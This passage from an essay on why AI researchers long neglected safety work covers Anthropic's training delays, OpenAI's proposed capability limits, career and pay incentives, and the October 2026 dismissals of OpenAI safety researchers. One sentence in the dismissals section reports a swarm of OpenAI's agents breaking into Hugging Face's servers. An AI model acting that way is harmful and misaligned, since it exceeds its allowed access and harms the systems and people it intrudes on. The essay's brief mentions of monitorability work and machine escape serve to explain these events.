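| 14-day wait after each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months for 60 to 90 days | About 3.5 to 5 months for 60 to 90 days | 126 days |

During the wait, research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. All these estimates are very uncertain, and they assume that the waits apply throughout the period of rapid progress. Even so, four months is far less than the "extra year or two" that Amodei had said could greatly reduce the risk. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared the September proposal to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 km/h while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon, but he changed the lower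 speed to 85 km/h after reading the November essay.

Anthropic's transfer of staff may matter more than either delay. Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to alignment and related projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). The 2025 headcount of the field listed only 40 technical safety researchers at the company. That figure was rough and the company has grown, but a transfer of this size is still a large increase if it lasts.

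It is less clear how much this hurt Anthropic. The company had just raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Investors do not seem to have thought that a six-week delay would lose it the race, though other news may have moved the price of such a newly listed company.

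### OpenAI's limits and the objections to coordination

On the day of Amodei's announcement, Altman and Brockman used OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* to propose "evolving limits" on how much smarter than people superintelligence becomes. They also wanted proof of sufficient safeguards before developers pass each threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes the proposal as one for AI companies to agree on.

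They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so lower is better. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but a model can become much better at long tasks without becoming much better at predicting text. OpenAI's principles also don't specify where the first limit should be or how quickly it may move. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) calls them "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

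Any agreement between the companies also raises a problem under antitrust law, which exists partly to stop competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. A joint limit on training can look like such an agreement. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Within days, according to an Associated Press report that month, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

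The legal risk is a fair reason for companies not to set limits privately, but they can still ask Congress to set limits for everyone, as Amodei did in November. Doing so exposes them to the charge of regulatory capture, which means shaping regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to control. Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had made this charge against Amodei's plan.

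The worry is reasonable. If complying with a safety law costs $50 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that brings in $50 billion, but half for one that brings in $100 million. Slowing every company equally would also help the leader stay ahead, and Karpf observes that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow. But the limits Amodei proposes apply to the most capable models, which small companies don't train. He also wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even when they have complied with the law, which a company looking for protection would have little reason to request.

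A rule can benefit Anthropic and still reduce the danger, so that benefit alone is a poor reason to reject it. It is a better reason to keep AI companies from writing the rules. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but doesn't think the AI industry should police it.

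## Careers, status and the cost of acting

Most AI researchers have never run a company, so the need to beat a rival can't explain why they didn't work on safety. But researchers who acted on a belief that powerful AI was near could still lose the respect of colleagues, the next grant, a well-paid job or the chance to work on the most interesting problem they knew. These risks have changed a lot since the 1950s.

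### Respectability

In the field's first two decades, a bold forecast did little harm to a career in AI and may have helped it. Patrick Winston, who directed MIT's AI laboratory, said in 1982 that when funding had been hard to get, "we found ourselves locked into ever-increasing exaggeration" (Fortune, quoted in Muehlhauser 2016). Sceptics were more likely to suffer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the field's optimism in a 1965 report for RAND, and later said that AI researchers at MIT didn't dare be seen having lunch with him. Muehlhauser thinks Dreyfus was largely right, and found that AI researchers hardly responded to his arguments. Simon and Minsky had already published their bold forecasts, so a fear of sounding too optimistic can't explain why they did so little about safety.

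By the mid-1970s the forecasts had become an embarrassment. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) wrote that AI had always been "on the border of respectability, and therefore on the border of crackpottery". He described colleagues who met this charge with great dignity but were privately proud of exploring weird ideas. In 1984, when companies were investing heavily in expert systems, McDermott moderated a panel of senior researchers who feared that expectations had again risen too high. They called the collapse they feared an "AI winter", and he urged the field to prevent it by "disciplining ourselves and educating the public".

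This caution was aimed at exaggeration, but it probably also made safety work harder to propose. Anyone who wanted money for research on controlling human-level machines had to say that such machines might be coming, a claim that had already embarrassed the field. A young researcher in 1985 who built a program to configure computer orders did not have to take a position on the distant future.

However, most researchers of the period had also become less optimistic, and someone who expects human-level AI to take a century could decide not to work on safety even if doing so posed no risk to their reputation. The people who kept making bold claims also seem to have kept their careers. Hans Moravec published his forecasts while working at Carnegie Mellon University and stayed there, and I. J. Good held a university chair in Virginia when he wrote about machines escaping their operators. They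 are a biased sample, since a student who gave up the subject after a supervisor laughed at it would have left no publications on it, but they show that the penalty wasn't always severe.

The clearest testimony about stigma comes from the 2000s. Shane Legg has recalled that talking about AGI early in that decade put a person on the lunatic fringe, and that he and his co-founders still met frequent eye-rolling at conferences when they started DeepMind in 2010. Legg believed that AGI might come within a few decades, so in his case the stigma was separate from any doubt about the date. He worked on AGI anyway, finding investors who shared his forecast and building a company around it. Someone who wanted to work only on safety had far fewer places to go, because the Singularity Institute was tiny and no large company was hiring for such work.

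By 2015 the subject had become somewhat more respectable. In *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile of Nick Bostrom, Khatchadourian (2015) reported that researchers who might have mocked Musk applied for his grants instead. Many prominent researchers still dismissed Bostrom's fears. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex", and Jaron Lanier of Microsoft said the debate was really about religion. Khatchadourian found that a growing number of researchers suspected the questions were worth studying, but that it was hard to take a public position between the two camps.

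The stigma around AI safety had weakened a great deal by May 2023, when the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. After that, it was harder to dismiss a doctoral student as a crackpot for having the same worry. The share of conference papers on safety rose more than fivefold from 2023 to 2026, though by then the field also had more money and better models to study.

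### What the field rewards

A researcher can escape ridicule and still have a poor career, because universities and companies hire largely on publications. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) examines the 100 most cited papers from the 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 meetings of NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. It analyzes what these papers present as worthwhile. Researchers write such papers to win over reviewers from their own field, so the papers are good evidence of what researchers believe their colleagues will reward.

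The team read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each paper, more than 3,500 sentences in total, and marked every value presented as desirable. For example, a claim that a new model outperforms older ones counted towards "performance". They started with seven ethical principles and user rights, added values as they found them, and ended up with 59. They also rated how far each paper connected its work to a need in society and how far it discussed possible harm.

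| What the paper did | Share of the 100 papers |
|---|---|
| Valued performance | 96% |
| Valued generalization (working on new data or tasks) | 89% |
| Valued building on past work | 88% |
| Valued quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Valued efficiency | 84% |
| Valued novelty | 77% |
| Mentioned a need in society | 32% |
| Rigorously explained how the work would meet that need | 4% |
| Mentioned possible harm without discussing it | 1% |
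| Discussed possible harm | 1% |

Only two of the 100 papers mentioned any possible harm. The other 98 included work on identifying people in images and on swapping faces in videos, where the potential for abuse is obvious.

Deciding which values a sentence expresses takes judgement, and pairs of annotators who checked 40% of the papers agreed only moderately about which values each paper contained. They agreed much more about the discussion of harm, scoring 0.79 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The larger limitation is that Birhane and colleagues chose famous papers, half of them from 2008 and 2009, when AI could do far less damage. Even if the 100 papers had been a random sample, finding one that discussed harm would be compatible with a true share of about 5%.

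The study also can't show that reviewers would have punished a paper for discussing harm. Authors may have seen no reason to use limited space on it. But leaving it out is enough to discourage safety work, because a student who copies the most successful papers will learn to report a better score on a standard test and omit what might go wrong.

A conference can fairly easily make researchers write about the harm their work might do. In 2020 NeurIPS began requiring a statement on each paper's broader impact, including possible harms, and the next year it replaced the statement with questions on a checklist. But many researchers will write a few vague sentences and carry on with the same work.

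*Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025) later covered far more papers in much less depth, using word lists to look for ten values in 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. Computer vision papers still emphasized performance, generalizability and novelty, and AI abstracts as a whole expressed seven of the ten values more often over time. The ten include ethics and effects on society, but Jiang and colleagues didn't count how many papers discuss harm. Abstracts would be a poor place to look for such discussion anyway, and Birhane and colleagues had found that automatic methods tend to miss values that authors express subtly.

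A small field also has trouble finding sympathetic reviewers. Suppose that a conference gives each paper three reviewers, picks them at random from the field, and that the share of reviewers who work on safety equals safety's share of papers. The chance that a safety paper gets at least one reviewer from its own subject is then:

In 2019: 1 − 0.997³ = 0.9%

In 2026: 1 − 0.917³ = 23%

Conferences try to match reviewers to subjects, so the real chances are better than this. But an early safety researcher was still likely to face reviewers who worked on something else and wanted to see a higher score on a familiar test. This disadvantage shrinks as a field grows, which may be one reason safety research grew slowly at first and much faster later.

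### Money

Large companies increasingly paid for the research that the field admired. Birhane and colleagues found that the share of admired papers with an author at a company rose from 24% in 2008 and 2009 to 55% in 2018 and 2019. According to Khatchadourian, companies in 2015 were hiring so many people with doctorates that researchers feared universities would have no top talent left.

In June 2025, Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. One such bonus would be about twice what Open Philanthropy gave to the whole AI safety field in 2024. Altman was describing a rival's tactics, and at most a few people received such offers, so his claim is weak evidence about pay in ordinary capabilities research jobs.

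People probably gave up much more money by leaving a frontier lab than by moving to a safety team inside one. Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI for about two years and left with shares worth roughly $1.7 million, which few charities or universities could match. An engineer who moves from capabilities to safety within the same company usually keeps their shares. Pay is therefore a good explanation for why people didn't leave to join a small nonprofit, but a much weaker one for why so few asked for a transfer.

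Owning shares can also influence what people believe. Kokotajlo told Goldman that the majority view and employees' incentives both shape what counts as reasonable inside a company. He wasn't surprised that AI companies conclude that their own victory would be good for humanity, because "that's the conclusion that is incentivized". The incentive doesn't make the conclusion false, but someone's confidence in it is weaker evidence if they would lose a fortune by changing their mind.

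### The appeal of discovery

Geoffrey Hinton gave a simpler reason in 2015. He had spent decades developing deep learning, the neural-network methods behind modern AI, and worked part-time for Google. At a meeting of the Royal Society in London, he told Bostrom that he didn't expect AI to be achieved before 2070 and that he was "in the camp that is hopeless". He thought political systems would use AI to terrorize people. Bostrom asked why he was doing the research.

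Hinton replied that he could give the usual justifications but admitted that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Khatchadourian, who overheard the conversation, likened the remark to one by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb. Oppenheimer had said that scientists go ahead with something "technically sweet" and argue about what to do with it only after it works.

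Khatchadourian then asked Hinton whether people could control an AI. Hinton compared this to a child controlling its parents, and said less intelligent things did not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones.

Hinton's answer that he was curious is unusually good evidence because it does not flatter him. He could have given a better-sounding reason, such as that AI would cure diseases or that somebody else would do the research anyway. But curiosity may not have been his only reason. He also expected AI to be more than fifty years away and thought the situation was hopeless, and someone who believes both has little reason to give up work they love.

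The appeal of discovery explains why people build AI better than it explains why they neglect safety, because safety research also has interesting problems. Chris Olah, for example, has spent years discovering what the parts inside neural networks do. But a researcher who builds a new system quickly learns whether it beats the old one. Before about 2020, much safety work concerned machines that didn't exist, and a researcher could spend years on it without finding out whether they were right.

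### Hinton and Bengio change course

Hinton left Google in May 2023, at 75. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on Google, and added that Google had acted very responsibly. He also said he was getting too old for technical work. A colleague of 35 would have given up much more by leaving. After that, he mostly gave warnings and did not start a safety research programme.

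Hinton's shorter timeline probably explains why he spoke out in 2023 better than his approaching retirement or how little he had to lose. In 2015 he was already 67, famous and well off, and could have retired and spoken out then. His forecast changed far more than his position after that. By the spring of 2023 he expected AI to surpass people in 5 to 20 years, though without much confidence, and new language models had persuaded him that digital minds might learn better than biological ones.

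Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, is an even better test because he didn't retire. In 2023, at 59, he began to move his own research at the University of Montreal towards safety. He later chaired an international scientific report on the subject, and in 2025 he launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop AI that explains the world without pursuing goals of its own. He had been tenured for many years before he changed direction, but his estimate of when powerful AI would arrive had moved from decades or more to between 5 and 20 years.

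Bengio has said that he knew the arguments about dangerous AI well before 2023, but didn't take them seriously enough because he wanted to feel good about his work. Tenure doesn't remove this motive, since even a professor with a secure job would have to admit that the work they are proudest of might do terrible harm. This is only one man's memory of his own motives, though it is an uncomfortable one to admit. The motive would be strongest in the people who had contributed most to AI.

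These two men acted after ChatGPT, when their forecasts changed. If risk to their careers or status had been the main obstacle, they would probably have acted earlier, when their positions became secure. Their cases are weak evidence about junior researchers, who had neither a prize nor tenure to protect them.

### Kokotajlo and OpenAI's exit agreements

Kokotajlo had much more to lose when he resigned from OpenAI in April 2024. The company asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it, and threatened to cancel shares they had already earned if they refused. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he said the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

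After Vox reported on the agreements in May 2024, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's earned shares and released most former employees from the promise. Altman said that he hadn't known about the threat, that OpenAI had never carried it out, and that he was embarrassed. So Kokotajlo did not have to lose the money, but he couldn't have known that when he refused. Very few people have been willing to lose so much money to be able to speak about AI, so his refusal is strong evidence that he believed what he said about the danger.

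The agreements also make earlier silence hard to interpret. Someone who left OpenAI before May 2024 and said nothing might have been satisfied with its work on safety, or might have signed one of them. Even Kokotajlo didn't leave as soon as he had doubts. He told Goldman that he had started to consider leaving before the board fired Altman in November 2023, and that in retrospect he should have left then. He also described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish. OpenAI did not respond to Goldman's request for comment on this.

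### The dismissals of October 2026

A larger dispute about speaking freely began on 1 October 2026, when The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate how a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, an independent nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident.

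OpenAI said that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it called this a "breach of trust" and said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI also told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details.

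The researchers gave a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him, in person and never in writing, that it had fired him because of how he communicated with METR. He said a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, so that people can still follow the models' reasoning. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired all three researchers for putting safety above the company's near-term interests.

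Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that the executive had given her access for recruiting. They write that she asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but the department didn't. Her inbox mixed the executive's messages with her own, and when she opened a sensitive one by accident, she reported it within minutes.

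In the letter, the three also deny leaking information to the press about new AI designs that would be harder to monitor. They point out that the resulting article undermined their work on limiting such designs.

Both sides could be partly right. Korbak and colleagues write that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, so managers may have sincerely seen a violation in what Korbak considered part of his job. OpenAI has a reason to look tolerant of dissent, and the researchers have reputations to defend. Without the evidence OpenAI relied on, outsiders can't tell whether the dismissals were justified.

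The dismissals could discourage other employees even if OpenAI had good reasons for them. Suppose that an engineer has $2 million in shares that they will lose if OpenAI dismisses them, and thinks that speaking frankly to an outside evaluator adds 3 percentage points to the chance of that:

0.03 × $2,000,000 = $60,000

The engineer alone would bear that expected loss, while everyone would benefit from a better evaluation. Clear rules could bring the expected loss close to zero for anyone who followed them, and the letter included a request that OpenAI set out how employees may work with outside organisations. Korbak and colleagues also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR. OpenAI has not done so, and in mid-November it announced agreements for METR and three other organisations to assess its work from inside the company.

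Acting in a large group is much safer than acting alone. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed the petition in July asking the government to help pace AI development. A company can't easily fire 394 people, some of them senior, and none of them had to handle confidential information to sign. This may be why far more people sign petitions than resign.

### Did the people with the least to lose act most?

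Several of the people with the most secure jobs, money and fame did very little safety work, which suggests that the risk to career, income or status was not the main obstacle. By 1970 Minsky and McCarthy ran famous laboratories and could choose their own research, but neither made the control of advanced machines a research subject. Elon Musk paid for safety research in 2015, but a decade later his own AI company had almost no safety staff, though he could easily have afforded them.

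Some people with far less security did act. Eliezer Yudkowsky was 20 and had no degree or academic position when he co-founded the Singularity Institute. In one sense he had little to lose, since he had no academic career to put at risk. But Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth, and the three researchers OpenAI dismissed had built their careers on safety work.

Researchers who change fields can lose more than job security. A tenured professor of computer vision can't easily be fired, but may have twenty years of expertise that would be worth much less in a new field, and doctoral students who need publications to find jobs. A new student has no such security but gives up almost nothing by choosing a safety topic, if a supervisor will accept it. This fits the finding that researchers with five years' experience or less are more sympathetic to alignment research.

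A better test could start from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, in which Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on the probability respondents gave to extremely bad outcomes. This finding doesn't show what any of them did. But if senior and junior researchers are about equally worried, a large difference in how much safety work they do would need some other explanation, such as what they would lose by doing it.

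The 2,328 safety papers in the conference count could supply the missing evidence. Someone could look up how long each author had been publishing, compare them with researchers who published other papers in the same year, and check whether people moved into safety soon after getting tenure. A jump after tenure would be good evidence that many researchers had been waiting for job security. If they moved mostly after the release of ChatGPT, whatever their rank, then Hinton and Bengio were more typical than one might expect from their fame.
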